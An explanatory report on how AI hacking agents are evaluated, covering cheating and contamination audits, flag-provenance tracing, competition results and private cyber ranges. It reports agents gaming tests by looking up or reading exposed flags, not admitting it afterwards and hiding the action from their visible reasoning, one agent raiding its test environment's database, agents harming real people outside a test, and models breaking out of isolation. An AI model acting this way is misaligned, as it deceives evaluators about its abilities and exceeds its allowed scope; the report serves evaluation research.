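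The researchers then repeated the test with two sets of rules. Under the standard rules, agents had to exploit the actual flaw and were not allowed to look for the flag or a solution. The severe rules listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure. The counts below leave out Grok 4.20, whose run under the standard rules failed, so each row covers 21 models and 483 attempts.

| Instructions | Successful runs | With no sign of cheating | With signs of cheating |
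|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 205 | 130 | 75 |
| Standard rules | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Severe rules | 181 | 173 | 8 |

The standard rules left the number of successes almost unchanged, but 44 more of them were clean. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. Without a rule it passed 19 challenges, only 8 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard rules it passed 20, all cleanly. So the agent could evidently solve most of these challenges without looking anything up, and 19 was a better estimate of its ability than 8. (The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four challenges by chance, but this gap is 12.)

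If a successful run shows signs of cheating, the tester should block the shortcut and rerun the challenge before recording a failure. The agent may be able to solve the challenge without the shortcut, even if it didn't try to in the first run.

Instructions are also a limited safeguard. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe rules. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a control on acquired contamination, because the instructions work only if the tested model obeys them.

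### How often do agents try?

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. AISI counts attempts to cheat even if they fail. A language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating. AISI checked the model against examples that people had identified, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds.

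It ran five models 475 times each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, with these results:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more. It says its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of those results.

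These rates are far below 37.1%, but the two studies are more consistent than they seem. Kouremetis and colleagues also calculated the share of all runs, successful or not, that included an attempt. It was 33.0% with no rule, 18.6% under the standard rules and 8.5% under the severe ones. AISI's tasks also had rules, and its rates are in roughly the same range as the last two figures.

Published rates differ mainly in what the researchers counted and what they divided it by:

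| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solves using an answer found online | All Cybench logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat, as described by Kouremetis and colleagues | Solves using write-ups or altered tests | Successful Cybench runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successful Cybench runs, no rule | 37.1% |
| AISI | Runs with any attempt to cheat | All runs on its own tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |

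Asking the model afterwards doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

The model's visible reasoning doesn't reliably show cheating either, so testers have to look at what the agent did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no hint of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. At other times, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

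Agents seem more likely to cheat when a test is broken. AISI accidentally misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve, and the agent's attempts to find a way round eventually set off a security alert. An evaluator who sees a lot of cheating on one challenge should first check that the challenge works.

### Tracing the flag to its source

All of these audits look for signs of cheating and treat a run without any as clean. The August 2026 paper *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* presents a method called CTF-ABACUS, which asks instead for positive evidence that the agent carried out an attack. It works through a trace like this:

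1. **Put the steps in order.** The agents use the D-CIPHER harness, so each run involves several copies of a model. The method merges their records into a single sequence of actions and results.
2. **Label each step.** A language model assigns every step to a phase, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it, and names the technique.
3. **Find the flag.** A program locates where the flag first appears and whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning.
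4. **Find the attack.** A language model picks out the first step that really exploits the target. It has no official solution to compare with, so it judges from what the agent did and what happened.
5. **Compare the two.** If the flag came from the target after the attack, the solve is verified. If it came from the target with no attack before it, the flag was merely exposed. People review the cases in which the flag appeared only in reasoning.

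For the baker puzzle, the attack would be to run a script that undoes all 31 shifts. If flag{count_the_days} first appears in the script's output, the solve is verified. If it first appears when the agent opens a stray file called notes.txt, the flag was exposed, even if the agent later writes the script.

Step 4 depends most on judgement, so the researchers had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do the labelling independently. In further checks, models scored how well the labels fitted the traces, and the average was 98.3 out of 100. This is only mildly reassuring, since each checker came from the same model family as the judge it checked.

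The human check is better evidence. Security researchers reviewed 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verified solves and 86.7% of the solves labelled as lacking an attack, which is consistent with 58 of 62 and 26 of 30. The second group is small, so the method's true error rate on exposed flags could be much higher.

The study covered 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and two other collections. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The paper gives some of the results as percentages or combined totals, which work out to these counts:

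| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a verified attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no attack before it | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked into the agent's instructions or context, guessed, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

People reviewed 127 flags that had first appeared in reasoning and judged 115 of them derived and 9 recalled. Those 9 are 7% of the reviewed flags and less than 1% of all 1,056 recovered flags.

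Lookups were also rare, probably in part because D-CIPHER doesn't normally come with a search tool. When *CTFusion* gave it one, it solved nearly twice as many challenges and copied many of the answers. How often agents look things up depends heavily on the tools the tester gives them.

In both of the paper's case studies, the agent couldn't reach its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program for an InterCode-CTF puzzle. It said the puzzle was well known and produced the flag without running anything. Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to a Cybench website, so it found the organisers' write-up on GitHub and took the flag from there. Ordinary scoring counted both runs as solves. But neither agent's failure to attack is much evidence of its ability, because the target wasn't available.

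### Do the scores and rankings hold up?

Verified attacks account for between 62% and 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Cybench has the lowest share. Counting only verified attacks lowers the six models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper writes these as plain percentages, but they fit its totals only as points. A relative fall would have to average 27%, since that is the share of flags without a verified attack.)

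Those reductions overestimate cheating. Of the 286 flags that fail the stricter standard, people judged that the agent had worked out 115 properly in its reasoning. Crediting those 115 would cut the average reduction from about 21 points to about 12.

The ranking of the models changes too. The rank correlation between the ordinary and verified scores is 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. All six reductions lie within 5.2 points of one another, so only models whose original scores were at least that close can have swapped places. The reduction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, averaging 11.4 points on CTFTiny, one of the other two collections, and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. The order of models a few points apart on InterCode-CTF may change after verification, but a strong model will probably still rank above a weak one.

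### An unverified solve isn't proof of cheating

Most of the unsupported solves involve exposed flags, and an agent that reads an exposed flag may have done what the challenge's author intended. Many beginners' puzzles consist of finding a string in a file. A judge could reasonably call the disk-image search in *Language Agents as Hackers* either an attack or just reading, and the CTF-ABACUS paper acknowledges that even people can't always resolve such cases. InterCode-CTF has many easy puzzles of this kind, which probably helps explain its large reduction.

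Sometimes the agent doesn't need to run anything. A capable model could read the baker's short message, try a few shifts in its reasoning and write down the result, leaving no attack for a judge to find. Something similar happened with a challenge called rev-76, where all six models recovered the flag without an attack and people judged that all six had derived it. All six also recovered the flag in another challenge, robust_cbc, without an attack, but that flag was exposed.

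A flaw in the challenge can also expose the flag, but only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both verified and unverified solves. One agent may notice an exposed flag while another goes straight to the attack.

Searching traces for suspicious commands barely works as a substitute for the full reconstruction, according to the paper. A keyword detector flagged 28.2% of the verified solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

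### A verified solve can still come from memory

CTF-ABACUS checks whether an agent carried out the attack, but it can't determine where the agent learned to do it. An agent trained on a write-up of the baker puzzle may open the files, write the 31-shift script from memory and get the flag from its output. The method would count that as a verified solve, just as if the agent had noticed the flaw itself.

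The four collections are public, so the models had plenty of chances to learn solutions to them. The figure of nine recalled flags is good evidence that agents seldom got their points by reciting a flag, but it is hardly any evidence of how often they followed a remembered method. Some recalled flags could also be missing from the count, because a model may remember a flag without mentioning it in its visible reasoning, then run an attack that produces it.

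The audit by Kouremetis and colleagues would also count a run as clean if the agent had remembered the whole solution. All 23 of its challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Some of the 44 extra clean solves under the standard rules may even have come from agents that recalled a method instead of looking it up. To check for this, testers need challenges that the model hasn't seen, or altered versions in which the old method fails.

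### Should the agent have internet access?

Cutting the agent off from the web prevents most lookups, but it can also make the test less like real hacking. Human attackers download tools, read manuals and search for error messages all the time. An agent that can't do these things may fail for reasons that wouldn't apply outside the test.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet mostly to install software. On security challenges, they also consulted documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of the factors of large numbers that is useful for breaking badly chosen encryption keys. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline, but to let agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites.

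An approved list is a good compromise, but it must be chosen carefully because ordinary tools can leak answers. Human players normally use FactorDB, but if someone has added the factors from an old challenge, an agent can skip the hardest step by looking them up. Installing software can also leak answers, as happened when an agent in *CTFusion* installed the benchmark's own package.

In a test of simulated networks that began in July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access to make their conditions more like those of a capable human attacker. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to act against real people outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, having tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen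 and reviewed how it designs tests. A realistic test can therefore harm outsiders as well as make the agent's score less trustworthy.

A tester who reports that an agent had no internet access may also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have got online. It missed another set in which the model also had access, and found them only in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Reviewing transcripts helps only if the tester picks the right ones, so recording network traffic from outside the agent's machine is safer than relying on the intended settings.

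Deliberate isolation can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In October, US agencies published voluntary guidance on securing such environments. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

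If a test can safely allow some web access, running it both with and without access is more informative than choosing one. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 old challenges offline and 60 with approved sites available. The tester can read the traces of the extra 20 to see whether the agent used the web to find a manual or a write-up of the solution. The offline score was too low if the agent mostly used manuals, and the online score was too high if it mostly used write-ups.

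When a challenge is private and no solution exists online, the tester can let the agent use online documentation and tools with much less risk that it will copy the answer. The agent may still find a description of the same flaw in other software, and it could still do damage outside the test.

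## How do agents do in competitions with new challenges?

A live hacking competition gives testers dozens of challenges that nobody outside the organising team has seen, and hundreds or thousands of people attempt them at the same time as the agent. AI agents did well at the easier events in 2025, but Claude solved nothing at the two hardest events it entered. By 2026, agents could solve nearly every challenge at some events, but so many human teams were also using AI that placings had become hard to interpret.

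### What a live competition rules out

A model released before a competition can't have trained on its challenges or their write-ups. Anthropic says this is one reason it entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. It says "we can be sure" that the model hadn't seen the answers in its training data, because the challenges were new to every competitor.

Solving challenges written for a new competition is good evidence against direct contamination, provided the challenges really are new. If a challenge reuses an old puzzle or a well-known trick, any model that trained on write-ups of earlier versions has an advantage. Human players benefit from this too. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the fastest human teams in a March 2025 competition credited long experience and familiarity with standard techniques for keeping pace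 with the agents. Recycled ideas therefore don't make the comparison with humans very unfair, but they do mean that an agent may be able to solve a new challenge without any new ideas.

An agent could also find a solution that someone leaked during the event. In 2026, picoCTF, the student competition that supplied InterCode-CTF's puzzles, ran for ten days. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work at the institute that runs picoCTF, say in *Skill or Shortcut?* that some participants' agents found websites claiming to list the flags and submitted the flags listed there. Those flags were fake, but real ones would have earned points.

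According to Kearns and colleagues, leaks have usually shown up as a late cluster of solves among weaker teams. A flag submitted minutes after a competition opens is therefore much better evidence of skill than one submitted on the ninth day.

The scoreboard also doesn't show how much a person helped, so readers have to rely on the entrants' own accounts. Some entrants let an agent run on its own, while others watch it and step in when it gets stuck.

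### Claude's seven competitions

Anthropic's entries covered a wide range of difficulty:

| Competition (2025) | Field | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate defence qualifier, February | 28 teams | 10th |
| picoCTF, March | 10,460 teams; aimed at high-school students | 297th, 32 of 41 solved |
| AI vs Human, March | 161 teams, open to anyone | 30th, 19 of 20 solved |
| Western collegiate defence regional, March | 9 college-level teams | 6th |
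| PlaidCTF, April | Expert-level | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Expert-level | None solved |
| Airbnb, June | About 180 teams from technology companies | 39th, 15 of 30 solved |

The two defence competitions provide little evidence about solving unseen puzzles, because teams in them keep a network running while the organisers attack it. In the qualifier, the attackers also went easier on Claude than on the human teams.

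Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced available model during picoCTF and the spring competitions that followed, and that staff gave only minimal help, usually when Claude needed software installed. Claude's autonomy varied. It made its slowest progress during part of picoCTF, when a researcher pasted challenges into the ordinary chat website by hand. It did much better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. At AI vs Human, the researcher started a script and went back to moving into a new apartment while Claude worked.

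Claude solved 78% of the challenges at picoCTF, then entered PlaidCTF within about a month and solved none. All of the challenges were new, so remembered flags can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that PlaidCTF was harder, since about 70% of the teams that entered it also solved nothing.

Claude scored zero at the DEF CON qualifier, but AI was still of some use there. In *Solving CTFs with AI Agents*, Green (2025), who played for the team that came second, describes using agents on a challenge called nfuncs. That team had some of the world's best players to direct the agents and solve everything else, so its placing is very weak evidence of what an agent could have done alone.

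### Nineteen challenges out of twenty

The non-profit Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box organised the AI vs Human competition for agents. It ran for 48 hours in March 2025 and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which Hack The Box rated from very easy to medium. Palisade had tried to set the difficulty so that an agent would solve about half of them, based on how its own older agent did on similar tasks. The best agents solved 19 of the 20.

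The organisers disagree about how many AI entrants solved 19 challenges. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade, list seven agents, four of which solved 19. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 and a sixth 18.

Anthropic's account suggests that Palisade's list is missing an agent. Claude's score and 30th place match those of an entrant called FCT, which finished behind only two other agents on that list, but Anthropic says Claude came fourth of eight AI teams. All three accounts would agree if one more agent had solved 19 challenges and placed between 22nd and 29th. Four agents with 19 solves are documented by name, but the true number was probably five of eight.

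The top agent was CAI, from a security start-up, which solved 19 challenges and finished 20th. Petrov and Volkov describe the event as a contest for fully autonomous agents, but *CAI* (2025), the developers' paper, describes their entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. The developers spent about 500 hours building its harness. An individual entrant called Imperturbable also solved 19 challenges, after spending 17 hours adapting existing tools. Imperturbable used part of that time to write prompts to stop the model from guessing flags based on the wording of the challenge.

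All the agents failed on the same challenge, which only about 14% of human teams solved. The best human teams still did better than the agents, and 19 of the roughly 150 active teams solved all 20 challenges.

A week later, four agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box event with 62 challenges. CAI solved 20, and Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Palisade's agents did poorly mostly because its harness wasn't designed to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. CAI was in 22nd place when its developers switched it off after three hours. It finished 859th because thousands of human teams could keep playing for days.

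### Top 5% of what?

Reports of these events often convert a placing into a percentile, which depends heavily on who is counted. Many teams register for a free online competition and never solve anything. Leaving them out makes the same results look less impressive:

| Agent and event | Place | Among all registered teams | Among teams that solved something | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
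| Claude, picoCTF | 297th | Top 2.8% | Top 4.5% | 78% |
| CAI, AI vs Human | 20th | Top 5.0% | Top 12.7% | 95% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% | 32% |

The second of these percentiles is more informative, but it still mixes professionals with people who briefly tried one challenge. It also can't be compared between events. Beating 95% of the teams at picoCTF is much easier than beating half of the dozen or so teams that reach a DEF CON final.

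An agent's placing can depend on its speed as well as on what it solved. The AI vs Human competition ranked tied teams by how quickly they finished. Claude started 32 minutes late because of an apartment move and placed 30th. Anthropic calculates that the same run would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

Early results can also make an agent look closer to the best human teams than it is. At the Airbnb competition, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th. Extra time hardly helped with the challenges it had not solved quickly.

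### Teams with AI and teams without

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026) includes data from two further competitions. The more useful comparison comes from the older one, NeuroGrid (November 2025), in which AI-augmented and human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges.

Across all active teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. The strongest human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the strongest AI team solved 32.

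This result is a year old, though some news coverage dated it to 2026, and agents have improved a lot since. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the correct date. Hack The Box doesn't name the models or describe how much each team's members did themselves. The 3.2 figure may overstate how much AI helped, because teams that set up agents may have been more serious competitors to begin with. That would also help explain why the advantage shrank among the top teams, where everyone was serious.

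The other competition was Hack The Box's 2026 event for business security teams, where 54 teams registered a total of 93 accounts for agents. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had at least one agent account, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th. The company says this doesn't prove that the agents caused the better results.

The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. AI's real contribution was probably much larger, since a person can get a flag from a model and submit it from their own account.

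Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from three the year before and two in 2024. Half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours of the event, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause of the faster solving, but the mix of challenges and competitors also changed, and its data can't separate these effects.

### Eighteenth at Codegate

The clearest recent test of an autonomous agent against elite teams was the final of the Codegate competition in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026. The university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum built the agent, and the organisers invited it to compete alongside 20 human teams from an online qualifier with 3,333 entrants. The agent and the teams had 24 hours to work on the same challenges, which one security company wrote.

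The agent finished 18th of 21, according to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news report. It would have come second in the junior division, where 20 finalists under 19 competed individually for 12 hours. The report doesn't give the underlying model or the number of challenges the agent solved, so the placing is hard to compare with other results.

The same journalist had reported from the venue on the first day, in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026), that the agent worked without human intervention. It was 18th after one hour and seventh after four, and an organiser said it had briefly ranked higher than seventh.

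The agent may have fallen back to 18th because it ran out of challenges it could solve, or because human teams submitted answers they had been holding back. An organiser told the reporter that many teams had solved challenges early on but were checking their answers before submitting them. If so, the early scoreboard overstated how well the agent was doing against them.

Codegate also used dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. Suppose a challenge is worth 1,000 points if one team solves it and 100 if all 21 do. An agent that quickly solves ten of the easier challenges may have several thousand points at first, but only 1,000 once every other team has solved them. A low placing can therefore mean that an agent solved few challenges or that it solved many that everyone else solved too.

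The agent finished behind 17 teams, but it was competing against experts who had AI agents of their own. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, concludes that the agent still couldn't surpass human strategy and judgement on complex problems, but also reports that strategies for combining several AI models helped decide who won. The agent's placing is evidence that expert direction still added something in July 2026, although the human teams may also have been using better models or spending more on them.

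Other autonomous entrants did better against weaker or less well-documented competitors. *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that its developers' own agent system, claw-stack, ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and placed 20th of 362 teams. In March 2026, the security company Tenzai said its autonomous system had ranked in the top 1% across several competitions, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026).

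Both results come from people promoting their own systems, who can choose which competitions to mention. The solve count is easier to interpret than the percentile. If claw-stack's account is accurate, an agent with no human help could solve about nine in ten challenges at an ordinary new competition, though that score only earned 20th place. Solving that many new challenges would rule out remembered flags as the main source of its score.

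### What happened to the scoreboards

picoCTF has the best data on how competitions changed. Kearns and colleagues compared six years of results and found a sharp break in 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 81% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until someone solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
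| Top teams that solved everything within 24 hours | 0% | 18% |

The five-minute figure could come from one or two very fast teams, because it records only the first solve of each challenge, but a few fast teams can't explain the other rows. In 2026, all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, and the solve rate on hard challenges across the whole field rose to more than 18%, from between 5% and 7% in earlier years. For comparison, Claude placed 297th in 2025 with 32 solves.

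Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools people used, so they argue that AI was the main cause by ruling out alternatives. They say the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked flags would have produced late solves by weaker teams, but the change appeared from the opening minutes and among the top-ranked teams. Stronger players don't explain the change well either, because newcomers did far better than in the past while returning players improved their rankings less often.

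The argument about leaks is convincing. The claim about difficulty depends more on the organisers' judgement, because they compared types of flaw rather than giving the same people old and new challenges. The evidence about returning players is weak, because rankings are relative, so not everyone can move up. But it's hard to think of anything other than AI that would cut the time to the first solve from 40 minutes to five in a year.

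Several experienced players describe the same change from the inside. Their accounts are testimony, and some of them have lost a hobby or a reputation to it, but they are consistent with the picoCTF data:

- *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is by someone who played for an international team that regularly placed in the top ten until the end of 2025. The author says that once Claude Opus 4.5 came out, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams could start one copy of the model per challenge, leave them for an hour, and then work on whatever remained. In the author's view, the scoreboard now measures spending and automation alongside security skill, and sometimes above it.
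- Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes BSidesSF 2026, where 16 teams solved everything and the top ten had fully automated their play. The winners ran several models at once, with a small one to finish the easiest challenges quickly and Opus 4.6 for those needing the deepest reasoning. The author had come fifth playing alone in 2025, and estimates that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.
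- *ritsec 2026* discusses a challenge with several steps, none of them very hard. The author thinks even a very good player would be unlikely to understand and finish them all in ten minutes, as many teams seemed to.

These changes make newer rankings harder to use as evidence about agents. In early 2025, an agent's rank mostly compared it with people, but in 2026 it compares the agent with an unknown mixture of people, people using agents, and other agents. *The CTF scene is dead* also reports that many strong teams have stopped playing or send fewer members, so the remaining humans may not be of the same standard as before. An agent could therefore improve a lot in a year and still rank lower.

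The number of new challenges an agent solves is less affected, because it doesn't depend on what other teams do. It still varies with the difficulty of the challenges, which testers used to judge partly by how many human teams solved each one. Now that most of the top teams use AI, a high solve rate might only mean that the challenge is easy for current models.

Organisers can't easily restore the comparison with human players by banning AI, because online players can ignore the ban. *The CTF scene is dead* calls such bans almost impossible to enforce. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful competition between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where participants can see how the others work.

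Meeting in person doesn't alone stop competitors from using AI, since the Codegate finalists sat in one room and still used it. Some organisers are also trying to write challenges that models can't easily solve. In *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a player at the April event reports that the organisers put a lot of effort into this and took advantage of having everyone at a physical venue. That may keep the contest interesting for humans, but it biases the event as a test of agents, because the organisers deliberately chose challenges that agents are likely to fail.

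## How do agents do on private tests and on real software?

In a private test, the evaluator decides what the agent knows at the start, how long it can run and how much help it gets, none of which a competition scoreboard shows. The evaluator can also choose tasks where a published solution would help little or not at all. By December 2026, the strongest agents could solve nearly all the private puzzles in one testing company's suite, break into a simulated corporate network that had no deliberate weakness, and find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. They still failed more than half of the testing company's tasks on real software.

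### New puzzles modelled on real hacks

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites that the two security companies built in 2025, each containing a flaw modelled on one from a real hack. The original victims included a bank, an airline and the AI company DeepSeek. An experienced human tester solved all ten to make sure they were fair. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, mostly for less than a dollar per success.

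The websites and flags were new, so the models can't have remembered a flag. But the test may still have derivative contamination, because a model could have read about the original hacks or many others like them. One agent's success was closer to recalling a pattern than to discovering a flaw. It recognised the software behind a website from the format of an error message, went straight to a weakness common in that software, and had the flag in six steps.

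The agents did worse when the obvious patterns didn't help. The one challenge that none of them solved required information from outside the target website, where they never looked. When Wiz Research and Irregular gave them the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it, they found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

Wiz also had an agent look for the cause of a real break-in at one of its customers. The agent started with three directories on the server and made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding it. A person who had watched the agent fail searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. This is a single case with a 2025 agent, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

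The total of nine solves also depends on how the testers counted, because they included three challenges on which agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Counting these challenges as solved is a sensible way to estimate a threat, since attackers can usually try again, but the score then rises with the number of attempts.

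In one run, an agent that had run out of attacks to try on the website began exploring its own test environment. It found the flag in a database that the testers had accidentally left accessible, and submitted it. The testers then fixed the environment.

### Puzzles written to be unfamiliar

Published solutions should help less with the puzzles in Irregular's private Atomic suite. According to Irregular, the best models scored close to zero on the suite's hard puzzles until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Scores on the public Cybench puzzles also rose most in the second half of 2025, reaching 82% in November.

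Scores rose on both Cybench and the hard private puzzles, which is good evidence that the models had become better at solving puzzles. If they had only memorised more Cybench solutions, their scores on the private puzzles should have stayed near zero. The rise is weaker evidence of how much better the models became, because Irregular averaged the results of different models at each date and changed the harness over time. Irregular lists better training data as one likely cause of the rise, and that data may have included similar types of puzzles.

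Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the suite's results for two OpenAI models from 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Average success rates were as follows:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |

Since GPT-6 Astra never failed on the first two types, the two challenges it didn't solve must both involve evasion. Evasion is also the only type on which the suite can still measure much improvement, and GPT-6 Astra did barely better there than the older model. So the skills that help an agent find a flaw don't seem to carry over automatically to avoiding detection.

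AISI uses a larger set of self-contained tasks, its narrow cyber suite, to estimate how long a task models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

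The suite can no longer measure the strongest models well. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five with the limit and the sixth once AISI removed it. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

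AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, so the task lengths are uncertain. The trend is more robust, since leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI doesn't say how many of the tasks are original or unpublished, so the trend is better evidence of how fast models are improving at hacking tasks than of how well they do on unseen ones.

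### A network with no planted route

Puzzles usually have one or two flaws, while an attack on a company can take dozens of steps. A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out such an attack on a simulated network. In one range, AISI's The Last Ones, an agent has to complete 32 steps against a small, weakly defended company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

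Irregular has a private set of ten multi-stage scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through the network as the intended solution. Someone could leak such a route, and it may resemble routes that other designers have planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with no deliberately planted route, so the designers had no solution that anyone could leak.

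Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. As Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains, the agents had to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and proved it by recovering a particular piece of password data. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

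| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The five hours in Constantin's title come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early.

AISI says that both successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up techniques. All this makes it unlikely that they were following a remembered attack from start to finish, although they could still use everything they had learned in training about the software in the network.

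Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Zorz list conditions that made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The network had automatic protection against malicious software, but no people or AI systems monitored it for attacks or responded to them. AISI also switched off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

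A mistake in the router's settings also helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had meant them to start outside the network and first break into machines on its edge. The agents still had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold that a real attacker would have had to gain. The test is therefore evidence that the agents can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

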